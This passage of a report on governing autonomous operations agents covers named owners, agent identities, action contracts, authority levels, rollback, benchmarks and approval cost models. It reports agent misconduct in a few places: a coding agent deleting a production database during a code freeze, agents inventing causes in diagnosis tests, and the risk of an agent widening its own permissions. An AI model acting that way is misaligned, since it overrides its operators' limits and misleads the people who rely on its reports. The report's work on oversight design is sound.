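It is better for one person to answer for an agent, with a deputy who has the same powers, while a team shares the work. A company might prefer to name the whole team as owner because a team can cover nights and holidays, but if five people own an agent, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked the catalogue. Tilley can leave some of the logs to others as long as she knows who reads them.

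Choosing between the agent owner and the service owner is harder when an agent works across many services. The owners of the 38 web services each know whether their own service can survive a restart, but none of them sees what the agent does on the other 37. Tilley should therefore answer for the agent wherever it acts. Each service owner should answer for letting the agent in and for telling Tilley about changes, such as a service starting to keep unsaved orders in memory. If the agent then restarts that service and loses the orders, the service owner has to explain why nobody warned Tilley. If the agent restarts a service that was never on the list, Tilley has to explain it. A service owner should also be able to withdraw a service at any time without Tilley's consent.

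The choice between a business owner and a technical owner depends on which mistakes the company most wants to prevent. The head of online sales knows what an hour of downtime costs, but probably can't tell whether an agent's permissions are too broad. An operations manager can judge that, so she is the better owner for an agent that repairs infrastructure. When an agent offers refunds or writes to customers, the hard part is usually deciding whether the action is appropriate, and a business owner is better placed to do that.

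The number of agents one person can own depends on how much the agents do. Suppose Tilley has four hours a week to oversee agents. She checks a tenth of each agent's actions, at six minutes per action, and spends another half hour per agent on its permissions and data sources. An agent that acts 100 times a week takes 90 minutes of her time, so she can own two of them. An agent that acts ten times a week takes 36 minutes, so she could own six. Even six may be too many if they all read the same catalogue, because one bad entry could cause several of them to act wrongly at once.

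### When the owner leaves

Companies already lose track of who owns their cloud systems. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, studied 100 resources, such as databases and load balancers, that one organisation kept on Amazon's cloud. The organisation used none of the standard owner or team labels. Companies usually record owners by hand, in an asset database or in a label on the resource, and the entries go out of date as people change jobs. The paper also cites a vendor's survey of 300 security and IT professionals, in which about half said they spent at least as much time coordinating repairs, including finding the right owner, as analysing the risk.

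Gilat and colleagues, who work for the security company Sola Security, built an AI system that infers who owns a resource from tickets, code history and audit logs. It found 92% of the known owners, weighted by how closely each was tied to the resource, while a general-purpose coding agent with no knowledge of the organisation found 55%. Nobody had a complete list of owners, so the researchers counted only people whom at least one of the two systems had found and the records confirmed. They were also testing their own system, and in only one organisation.

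Even a perfect version of this system would find people who had built or maintained something, and they may not have agreed to answer for it. It would help draw up a shortlist when an agent has lost its owner, but someone on it still has to accept the job. Gilat and colleagues never count a software account, or a person who has left, as an owner. Companies should apply the same rule to their agents.

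If Tilley resigns, Dudek could take over for up to 30 days while the chief technology officer finds a successor. If nobody has accepted the role by then, the agent should drop to L2, where it can investigate but not change anything. Engineers would then have to restart services by hand and some outages would last longer, which gives the chief technology officer a good reason to fill the post quickly. The new owner should review the agent's permissions before accepting them, since Tilley may have granted some for a project that ended long ago.

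### Why an agent needs its own identity

Tilley's departure would cause more trouble if the agent had been logging in with her credentials. Closing her account would disable the agent, perhaps in the middle of an incident, but leaving it open would let her keep her access after she left. Even while she worked there, the logs would list the agent's 3 a.m. machine restarts under her name, though she was asleep.

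The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance many companies follow, worked on this problem through 2026, starting in February with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST used the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited supervision.

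NIST argued against shared credentials in a blog post on 27 August, which the Japanese technology site @IT covered in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. When a user gives an agent her login, it becomes hard to establish who carried out an action, which matters legally in areas such as payments and medical records. The agent also gets all of her permissions, usually far more than it needs, and can use them across many systems very quickly. Amazon had a version of this problem when one of its coding agents worked with an operator's permissions. An agent may also find other credentials left in a file and use them to gain more access. NIST recommends giving short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials, with only the access they need.

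NIST published ten design principles for AI agents on 27 October, after receiving more than 600 responses to the February draft. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so for now buyers have reason to be sceptical of a product that claims to satisfy all ten. NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

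Tracing an agent to the person who launched it does not necessarily identify its owner. In the database case, the on-call engineer launched the agent but did not own it. A useful log entry would therefore name the agent, the person it was acting for and its owner: "OPS-014 restarted web server 7 for the on-call engineer; owner J. Tilley."

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly recommends a unique identity for each agent, a central catalogue of all identities and their permissions, and a record of whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. It also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. However, it allows a company to tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent cannot be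 accountable, so the company should follow the chain of supervision until it reaches a person.

### Dividing the work around the owner

One owner cannot do everything. IMDA suggests how to divide the work within a company in version 1.5 of its framework, which it published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the framework as guidance, and IMDA presents the division below as an example that companies can adapt. The last column applies this division to the restart agent.

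| Group | What IMDA suggests it does | For the restart agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers, such as board members, executives and department heads | Set the goals, permitted uses, limits on data, approach to risk and escalation process | Allow restarts of web services but not databases |
| Product teams, including managers, designers and engineers | Design, build, test and monitor the agent; control its rollout; teach people to use it responsibly | Try it on three services before adding the rest |
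| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum protections, model threats and regularly attack the agent to find weaknesses | Test whether a forged log entry can trigger a restart |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, complete training, follow policy and report faults promptly | Report that it named the wrong cluster |

This division is sensible, but it assigns duties to groups and does not specify who can stop the agent or who pays for repairs. A company could therefore follow every row and still have no one to call during an overnight incident.

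One of the framework's case studies comes closer to naming a person. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and each use has a "use case owner". The owner confirms a genuine business need and remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A separate technical team builds and monitors the system, a risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Because of that check, the owner can leave the technical details to others. The owner of a restart agent needs to understand its permissions much better, because a bad restart takes effect at once. The case study is PwC's description of its own arrangements and includes no evidence of how well they work.

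### What banks do with trading algorithms

Banks have faced a similar problem for years, because trading algorithms place orders faster than anyone can approve them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms in the UK, published its supervisory statement *Algorithmic trading* on 15 June 2018. The PRA expects every algorithm to have owners before the firm approves it. These owners are accountable for the algorithm's use and performance, including making sure the firm has tested it properly.

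The PRA expects the firm to identify a senior manager, above the owners, who is responsible for algorithmic trading, and to record this in that manager's Statement of Responsibilities. This document is part of the Senior Managers Regime, which lets regulators take action against executives who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their area. In 2023, the PRA fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank £81,620 for his part in a failed computer migration, although that case did not involve a trading algorithm.

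Each firm must also be able to show the PRA a single inventory of its algorithms. It lists each algorithm's unique identifier, owner, status, approval and retirement dates, approved uses and any restrictions. Staff who did not develop the algorithms review the inventory at least once a year. If the firm adapts an algorithm for another region, it must test and approve that version as a new algorithm. The PRA also warns firms not to break a large change into small ones that would get less scrutiny. A company could use the same rules to decide when an agent needs a new ownership record. Ten identical copies of the restart agent could share one record, but a copy with access to databases would need its own.

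A second inventory covers risk controls, such as limits on the size of an order. Each control has its own owner and a list of people who can change its settings. The retailer had no such inventory. It had an owner for the agent but none for the approval step, which may be why nobody noticed that the approver saw only one line of text.

The comparison has limits. The statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not evidence that firms with inventories have fewer accidents. A trading algorithm also has a fairly narrow job, while an agent with a command line can do almost anything its permissions allow, so it is harder to describe what the company has approved. And an ordinary retailer has no regulator who will ask to see the inventory, so its board would have to ask.

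### Who owns AI at the top of a company

Many companies lack a clear senior owner. *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (Thies and Jayne, 2026) reports that 48% of the 116 respondents to the Pearl Meyer survey said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI. Top executives are the most likely to be the senior owner, but 34% of them said this was clear, compared with 57% of respondents below them. Only 11% of all respondents listed decision rights and accountability among the main changes AI was bringing to their organisation, while 42% listed data governance and infrastructure.

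An earlier Pearl Meyer poll suggests why. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* that 90% of board members said leading AI was a job for the top executives and their direct reports. The executives disagreed about who was accountable for AI strategy: 32% named top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. The business leaders in the Wharton survey were similarly divided over whom to blame for an agent's mistake.

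Both Pearl Meyer samples were small. The earlier one included only 11 board members (Jayne and Thies, 2026, *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not*), and the later one had about 35 top executives. The questions were also about AI in general rather than agents. Thies told Gerut that top executives are not very worried about who owns AI because so many of them are involved with it. Shared involvement is a reasonable way to run a company's AI strategy, but it works badly for an agent that can restart production systems, because somebody has to be able to decide within minutes.

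### What happens when the agent is an "employee"

Some companies give an agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this changes how carefully managers check the agent's work. The press report that managers checked an AI "team member" less closely was based on this experiment, but the paper's results are more limited than the report suggests.

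The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said that their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment, and 813 completed it and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers told some that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that it was a human employee called Alex.

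Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. But among managers whose organisations already put agents on their org charts, those who thought an AI employee had written the documents did worse at finding errors than those who thought a tool had. Their average score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were correct, was 7 percentage points (about 16%) lower.

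Wiles and colleagues found that managers were more likely to ask for someone else to review documents when the AI was labeled an "AI employee" rather than a "tool." Managers who asked earned money if they had missed most of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. With the "tool" label, 50% asked for another review, and the "AI employee" label raised this by 22 percentage points. Managers who saw the "AI employee" label also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. One manager said in an interview that if the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

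During an outage, an approver who checks less and passes the request to a colleague would use up time, and the colleague may assume that she has already checked it. But the experiment involved budgets and job descriptions rather than live systems, and the paper is a preliminary draft. The key group, people from organisations with agents on their charts, was also fairly small, with about 190 people across the three labels if it made up 23% of those who finished. Those organisations chose to put agents on their charts, so they may differ from others in ways that matter, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they compared managers by AI use, industry or company size.

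The paper recommends pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting review standards so that managers check the work themselves instead of asking for another review. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test whether naming an owner restores careful checking. A simple precaution is to list the agent on the chart as a system that Tilley runs rather than as a member of her team.

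### Signs of a nominal owner

A company can check most of its ownership records in an afternoon by asking each owner which systems their agent can change, then comparing the answer with the agent's actual permissions. If the record puts databases off limits but the agent's account can restart them, nobody has been maintaining the record or the permissions.

If an agent acts 100 times a week and in a year its owner has never narrowed a permission, questioned an action or turned down a request for more access, she probably isn't paying attention. The same record is less worrying for an agent that acts twice a month, since its owner may have no reason to intervene for a long time. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate can be another sign of automation bias. An owner needs these figures to know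 whether the approvals for her agent are a real safeguard.

There are also simpler signs that an agent has an accountable owner only on paper. The owner learned of her role from an auditor, her deputy left in the spring, or she is listed as the owner of 40 agents only because she managed the team that installed them.

The most useful test of a named owner is to ask them to stop the agent on a quiet day and time how long it takes. The PRA similarly expects banks to test the controls that stop their trading algorithms, including how fast they work. If the owner has to ask another team for access, the company should give them that access or name an owner who already has it.

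## Deciding in advance what an agent may do

At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, OPS-014 restarts a stalled web server. Tilley is asleep, and nobody has paged the on-call engineer. Tilley approved this kind of restart in March, when she signed the record that put single-machine restarts at L4.

Her decision was a pre-authorisation, which lets an agent take a defined class of action without asking. Most of the accountability for what the agent does rests on that decision, partly because there may be no later human decision to examine. An agent that acts 100 times a week takes about 5,000 actions a year on the same few signatures, and a mistake in the terms can affect any of those actions.

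Ghanem calls the permitted area an "action envelope" and wants an accountable person to set it. Any action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent may not take it. Ghanem also says only people should change the envelope. If an agent could widen its own permissions, the limits originally signed off on would do little to constrain it.

### Who signs

Several people need to sign, because nobody knows everything that the decision depends on.

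| Signatory | What they vouch for |
|---|---|
| Agent owner | The agent's account can do only what the terms allow, the agent has passed the agreed tests, and someone will check its actions |
| Service owner | The service can survive the action, and the team will report any change that makes this untrue |
| Security team | An intruder could not easily trigger the action, steal the agent's credentials or get round its limits |
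| Executive or risk team | The company accepts the harm that could still happen and can pay to repair it |

The restart needs the first three signatures. A sensible rule would also require an executive's signature if one wrong action could cost more than Tilley's £25,000 repair budget. Ghanem would go further and require the person who sets the envelope to be independent of the team that builds or operates the AI models. Tilley runs the agent and gets the credit when it works, so on this view she should not set its limits alone. She still has to sign, because she knows best what the agent can do.

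It helps to write down what each signatory vouches for, because a written statement can later be shown to be false. In the wrong-cluster case, the database team would have had to confirm that the names in the catalogue matched its clusters. The team would have either corrected the old entry or signed a false statement, and either way the retailer would have known whom to ask.

### The action contract

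Zhao and colleagues argue that progress comes from building a library of reversible actions, each with terms that software can check, rather than from giving agents broader command-line access. An action's terms form its action contract. The contract below covers a single action by OPS-014 and uses invented figures.

| Field | Restart one web server |
|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any web server in the 38 listed services, identified by the permanent machine number in the alert |
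| Preconditions | The server has failed its health checks for two minutes, at least 80% of the service's other servers are healthy, and nobody else is changing the service |
| Preview | The exact command, the server, its service and the number of customers connected |
| Limit on blast radius | One server at a time, three an hour in any service and ten an hour overall |
| Check afterwards | Within five minutes, the server is healthy and the service meets its speed and error targets |
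| Rollback | None for the restart itself; if the check fails, the agent keeps the server out of use and pages the on-call engineer |
| Expiry | 1 September, or the arrival of a new model version if that is sooner |

The target needs an identifier that doesn't change when somebody renames or moves the system, unlike the catalogue name in the wrong-cluster case. Preconditions have to be facts that software can test, which rules out "if a restart seems safe". Software should test them immediately before the command runs, because conditions may have changed since the plan was made.

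An approver reads the preview at L3, but nobody does at L4, so a separate program has to compare the preview with the contract and block the command if they differ. The preview is still worth keeping because it shows what the agent was about to do, even if the command then fails.

An agent limited to restarting one server at a time could still restart all 12 servers in a service within 15 minutes, so the contract also has hourly limits. The overall limit protects against mistaken restarts with a shared cause, such as a faulty monitoring tool that reports healthy servers as dead.

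The check after an agent acts should test whether the service works, for example whether customers can pay once a server has restarted. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful reply from the platform shows only that it accepted the command.

Rollback is often the hardest field to fill in honestly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that true rollback needs an inverse for every operation that restores the outside system. Some operations, such as sending an email, have no inverse. Restoring an old state can also cause damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, describes cases in which a restored agent repeated something it had already done or regained a permission that should have lapsed. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey dealt with rollback, and none measured whether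 the agent recovered. A company should therefore run its own test of an undo before anyone signs.

An expiry date forces the signatories to review a decision they may have forgotten. The agent's actions can also have expiry dates. If an agent blocks a suspicious network address for only one hour, a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it.

### Rules that software enforces

A contract gives little protection if it exists only as instructions to the agent. In 2025, during a publicised trial, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database although the user had told it about a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Ghanem recounts that Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible".

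The data was restored from a snapshot the platform had kept. In response, Replit mostly changed what the agent could access. It automatically separated development data from production data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A firmer instruction from the user would not have removed the agent's access.

OPS-014's account should therefore have no permission to touch databases, whatever its instructions say. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping passwords and unrestricted command lines out of the model's reach and having a separate program hold the credentials and check each request. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built along these lines. One of its agents plans, another can only read, and a third can make changes, but only with commands on an approved list. The system logs every change. An approved list won't stop a permitted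 command from reaching the wrong server, so the program that checks requests also has to check the target.

### Six actions, from scaling up to deleting data

Ghanem thinks an agent's freedom should depend most on whether its actions can be reversed, because the harm from an error is limited if the company can undo it. He also considers how much harm the action could do, how little time there is to decide, whether something independent of the agent can check the result, and whether an attacker could influence the evidence. The table sorts six common actions mainly by reversibility and reach. The levels are starting points for a company with ordinary systems.

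| Action | Can someone undo it? | What could a mistake reach? | Starting authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up | Yes, by removing the new machines | The cloud bill and shared databases | L4, with a cap |
| Restart a process | No, but most services recover within a minute | Requests in progress and data held only in memory | L4 if the service keeps nothing important in memory, otherwise L3 |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, if reconnecting it works remotely | One person's work | L4 with an automatic end, after a test of reconnection |
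| Disable an account | Usually, within minutes | One person, or every program that uses the account | L4 for a short suspension of an ordinary staff account, otherwise L3 |
| Roll back a release | Only if the old version can read the new data | Every customer of the service | L3 |
| Delete a volume | Only from a backup | All the data on it | L2, so the agent may only recommend it |

Scaling up is the easiest action to undo, but it can still do harm. Each new web server opens its own connections to the database. In the checkout outage, where the database had run out of connections, 20 more web servers would have made the outage worse. The contract should require spare database connections as well as a cap on new machines.

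A restart ranks close behind, even though nobody can reverse it. Most web servers keep their important data elsewhere, so a mistaken restart causes a few failed page loads. A restart also erases evidence in memory, so the agent should save a copy first if the service can wait a few seconds. Restarting the accounts database lost 60 gift cards, which is why the contract has to specify the kind of system as well as the kind of action.

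Isolating a laptop cuts it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. The owner loses at most an afternoon's work, unless the owner is an engineer fixing an outage, in which case isolation could delay the fix. Isolation can also cut the connection the company would use to release the laptop. Ghanem allows automatic isolation of a production machine only where automatic restoration exists and has been tested; otherwise a person should approve each case. The same condition makes sense for laptops, along with a limit on how many the agent can isolate in an hour, so that an attacker who can fake the warning signs can't get it to disconnect the whole company.

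A disabled account can be re-enabled with one click, but it is much harder to judge how many people and systems disabling it will affect. Disabling a staff account affects one person, while a similar-looking account may belong to the program that sends payments to the bank, and disabling that one stops all of them. Administrators' accounts should be L3 too, because disabling them could lock out the people trying to remove an intruder.

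In the payment outage, a rollback charged 400 customers twice, even though undoing a change looks like the safest action on the list. The service owner could move rollbacks to L4 for releases that don't change how the service stores data, if the team has rehearsed the rollback. Someone has to confirm both conditions for each release, so a general sign-off in March is not enough.

Deleting a storage volume is the clearest case for requiring a person's approval. There is often a good reason to delete one, such as a full disk, but there is usually a safer way to free space. The company could let the agent detach an unused volume and keep it for 30 days, so that the removal can be reversed. A backup justifies less caution about deletion only if somebody has recently restored data from it.

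### When every step is approved but the result is not

OPS-014 needs approval to remove machines. Suppose that a service has 12 servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and customers are sending 960, so each server handles 80. One server becomes unhealthy, and the approver agrees to let the agent remove it, which raises the load on each of the others to 87. A second removal raises it to 96. The agent then asks to remove a third, and the approver, who sees one unhealthy server and nine healthy ones, agrees again. Each remaining server now gets about 107 requests a second, more than it can handle. The servers start to fail their health checks, and the agent prepares more removal requests.

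Each approval was reasonable given what the request showed, but nobody was asked to approve running the service on nine servers. If the three requests went to different people, none of them could have seen the pattern. The approvers should answer for the removals they agreed to, but Tilley has to explain why the requests omitted the remaining capacity. A better request would show the whole plan and the state it would leave the service in. The contract should also set a minimum of ten working servers, and going below it should require a new decision, regardless of how many removals have been approved.

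Security work has the same problem. An agent may have permission to read customer records, compress files and send diagnostic files to a supplier. Together, those permissions allow it to send the customer records to the supplier.

A combined result is also harder to undo. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a task that edits files, adds rows to a database, changes a configuration and calls a web service. The systems involved keep track of old versions in different ways, if at all. The paper proposes giving the task the same identifier in every system, so that a controlling program can later find and reverse all of its changes. If several agents have changed the same systems, undoing one agent's work must not erase another's. The paper does not settle whether to undo a whole task or only part of it, so buyers have reason to be wary of a product that promises to undo any change.

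Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tackle the problem by judging a whole plan by its result. Their system gives the service a severity score:

severity = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service targets) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each kind of trouble matters. The agent records the state of the service, runs a plan of up to 20 commands, and recalculates the score. If the score is higher or the service has crashed, another agent restores the recorded state. Otherwise, the changes stay. STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo, or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

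In one of the paper's examples, a plan to install a faulty version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the system undoes it, returning the score to 15. A successful upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. A rule that judged each command separately would have stopped the successful upgrade halfway.

The guarantee that the service will not end up worse only compares its state before and after a plan, so customers still experience any disruption while the plan runs. The score also includes only what somebody chose to measure. Charging 400 customers twice might set off no alerts, so STRATUS could have kept the bad payment rollback and recorded it as a success. The service owner should therefore take responsibility for the score as well as the action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when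 an application keeps its own data or affects outside systems.

On two sets of simulated operations problems, STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. Their tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are now old models, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The rollback rule will probably stay relevant longer because it does not depend on the model.

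### Evidence before more authority

An agent should earn each increase in authority through tests that resemble the work it will do. Tilley uses replay, which gives the agent records of past incidents and compares its proposals with what engineers did. Replay is safe and takes few resources, but the records reflect hindsight, and the agent never sees how a system would have reacted to its proposal. A test environment can show those reactions and is also the place to test the undo.

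In shadow running, the agent investigates live incidents and records what it would do, but can't do it. This shows Tilley how the agent handles missing data and misleading alerts, but not whether its proposals would have worked, because nobody carried them out. To find that out, she needs a limited production trial, in which the agent acts on perhaps three of the 38 services while engineers handle similar ones by hand. Zhao and colleagues insist that nobody should claim more for a system than its most realistic test supports. A good replay score is a reason to start shadow running, but it can't justify L4.

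These trials need to be longer than most people expect. Suppose OPS-014 proposes 100 restarts in shadow running and all are right. If its true error rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect run, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 100 restarts a week, a 3% error rate means three bad restarts every week. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, Tilley would need about 3,000 clean proposals, or 30 weeks' worth. An action that comes up twice a year will never build such a record, so it should normally stay at L3.

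Research on diagnosis also suggests caution. Older tests often recorded only which component had failed, and an agent could name it without understanding how the failure had spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults and reconstructed the path from each cause to its symptoms. Zhao and colleagues report that on its 500 cases, agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time, followed a verified path 61.5% of the time and found the complete set of causes only 20.7% of the time. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) also found, in its own tests, that agents were better at naming the affected components than the links between them. An agent that finds only one of two causes might fix it, see the service improve and stop, leaving the other cause in place.

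Zhao and colleagues report that agents also invented causes in up to 40% of cases in ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 on-call tasks published in July 2026. A company should not treat the figures as estimates for its own agent, because the tasks all used one test system, 40% is the worst figure rather than the average, and Zhao and colleagues do not say which models produced either set of results.

*CTBench* (2026), published in August, tested agents on telecom networks. The coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, failed to give the exact set of causes in 66 of 126 tasks, and HermesAgent, using Qwen3.7-Max, failed in 94. Badly formatted answers also counted as failures, but when the researchers read the failed attempts, they found that the agents had often run useful commands and seen the right evidence, then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Both agents failed on 60 of the tasks. HermesAgent could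 therefore have supplied the right answer in only six of Codex's 66 failures, so a second agent may be a much weaker check than it appears.

Even these tests may be too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that popular test sets were so simple that they may exaggerate how well diagnostic methods work. Buyers should also check how many attempts a score allows. Yang and colleagues report that their system solved 66.3% of 86 tasks, but they counted the best of five attempts, which isn't possible for an agent working on a live outage.

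These results matter less for restarts than for rollbacks. Chen and colleagues note that engineers can often repair a service without knowing the cause, by moving work off a faulty machine or restarting a program. OPS-014's contract relies on failed health checks, which software can verify, so restarting a stalled server can be the right action even if the agent is wrong about why it stalled. A rollback, however, helps only if the agent has correctly diagnosed which release is at fault.

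Narya, the older system for preventing virtual-machine failures, is an example of a system with good evidence behind it. Zhao and colleagues count nine production experiments in addition to its fifteen-month record. They recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically, and cite Narya's small set of actions as an example.

Production results for newer agents are starting to appear too. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, describes an agent called DualLane, with a reported offline accuracy of 96.5% but 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year of use. The review cautions that every production report it found came from the company that built the agent, and that none of the results had been independently replicated. Tilley should ask a vendor for its agent's rate of harmful actions as well as its accuracy, and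 then run her own trial.

### Taking authority away

A company should define when an agent loses authority as clearly as when it gains it. Zhao and colleagues treat promotion as a decision that people can reverse, and would send an agent back to shadow running when its unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data it relies on changes. The table gives triggers for OPS-014. Its thresholds are invented.

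| Trigger | Who must act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent harms a service or acts outside its contract | On-call engineer or incident commander | Stop it at once |
| More than 2% of restarts in a month fail the check afterwards | Agent owner | Return restarts to L3 |
| The vendor changes the model, or the company changes the agent's tools or data | Agent owner | Return to shadow running until the agent passes the tests again |
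| A service starts keeping important data in memory | Service owner | Withdraw the service |
| Someone may have tampered with the logs or stolen the agent's credentials | Security team | Revoke the credentials |
| The contract expires, or a signatory leaves and nobody replaces them | Nobody; the permission ends automatically | The agent owner must collect new signatures |

The rule should say that the on-call engineer "must" stop a harmful agent, not that she "may". If she only has the right to stop it, she might wait for someone more senior. A duty means she doesn't need to justify the interruption, and her manager can reasonably ask why if she lets the agent continue. The company should not punish her for a stop that turns out to have been unnecessary, since restarting servers by hand usually takes only an hour or two.

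A change by the vendor is the easiest trigger to miss. The vendor may move OPS-014 to a new model without changing its name, permissions or contract, and six months of test results would then be results for the old model. The company should make advance notice of such changes a condition of buying the agent. If the vendor won't agree, Tilley should run a fixed set of past incidents through the agent every week and check whether its proposals have changed.

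Tilley also has reasons to delay returning the agent to L3. She argued for the agent, her team relies on it at night, and the change would mean waking people up. So she should not be the only person who sees the failure rate. If the security team and the service owners get the same monthly figures, they can ask why restarts are still at L4 when 3% of them failed.

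## Choosing between automatic action and human approval when time is short

Returning OPS-014's restarts to L3 would require a person to approve each one, and customers would wait while she decided. The delay is justified if she regularly stops serious mistakes, but it brings little benefit if she approves almost everything.

### A simple cost model

A rough calculation can show which of these is closer to the truth. The one below uses invented figures for illustration and is based on the earlier payment outage, just after an agent has proposed rolling back the release.

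| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss for each minute the outage continues | $2,000 |
| T | Delay while someone reads and approves the proposal | 6 minutes |
| p | Chance that the proposal is wrong | 0.1 |
| H | Harm if the agent carries out a wrong proposal | $1 million or $100,000 |
| q | Share of wrong proposals that the approver catches | 0.5 if attentive, 0.05 if not |

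The average cost of each arrangement is then:

automatic action = p × H

human approval = L × T + p × (1 − q) × H

Human approval is the better choice when the harm the approver prevents on average (p × q × H) is greater than the loss from waiting for approval (L × T).

The company could also do without the agent. An engineer who starts from scratch needs 40 minutes, which costs $80,000. The table compares the options for two kinds of release. A wrong rollback does $1 million of harm if the release changed how the service stores payments, and $100,000 if it left the stored data alone.

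| Arrangement | H = $1 million | H = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Attentive approval (q = 0.5) | $62,000 | $17,000 |
| Rubber-stamped approval (q = 0.05) | $107,000 | $21,500 |
| Engineer fixes it by hand | $80,000 | $80,000 |

For the riskier release, an attentive approver is the best choice and an inattentive one is the worst, because waiting for approval costs $12,000 and an inattentive approver prevents only $5,000 of harm. An approver has to catch 12% of the wrong proposals to justify the wait, and 32% to match the result of leaving the job to an engineer. For the safer release, even a perfect approver would not be worth the six-minute wait, because she could prevent at most $10,000 of harm and the wait costs $12,000.

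### What the model leaves out

The most generous assumption is that the engineer's own fix never goes wrong, and almost any agent will look bad by that standard. If she made the same $1 million mistake 3% of the time, fixing the riskier release by hand would cost $110,000 on average, more than any other option.

When the approver catches a wrong proposal, somebody still has to end the outage, which adds $4,000 to the average cost of attentive approval for the riskier release. She will also reject some good proposals. If she rejects 5% of them and an engineer has to take over each time, the average cost rises by another $3,600. Neither correction changes the ranking here, but both would matter if the options were closer in cost.

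The model also treats p and q as fixed and judges each proposal separately, so it does not account for incidents that confuse both the agent and the approver, or for approvals that are each reasonable but together cause a disaster. It works with averages, so it understates what a small company should pay to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million loss that it could not survive, particularly if some of the loss would fall on its customers.

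The hardest problem is estimating p and H. Zhao and colleagues found no controlled production results for language-model agents that can make changes, so a company has to rely on its own trials and test a range of values. For example, if the agent improves and p falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the approver has to catch 60% of the wrong proposals to justify the same six minutes for the riskier release. As the agent becomes more reliable, approval becomes harder to justify and the approver gets less practice at spotting errors.

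### How quickly attackers move

Loss per minute varies too much between companies for a general figure to be useful, but there are figures for how much time defenders have during an intrusion. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system. For criminal groups, the average in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes.

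CrowdStrike sells tools for stopping such attacks, and its figures come from the intrusions it observed. Defenders also have less time than the average, because that time starts when the intruder gets in and the alert may come much later.

The L × T part of the model doesn't fit an intrusion very well, because the damage jumps when the intruder reaches another machine, which is called breakout. Estimating the chance of breakout during the wait makes more sense. If breakout takes 29 minutes on average and is equally likely in every minute until it happens, the chance during a six-minute wait is about 19%. If a breakout costs $500,000 and half of all alerts are false alarms, waiting costs an average of about $47,000 per alert. Automatically isolating the suspect laptop costs about $1,000 per alert if a mistaken isolation wastes $2,000 of someone's time.

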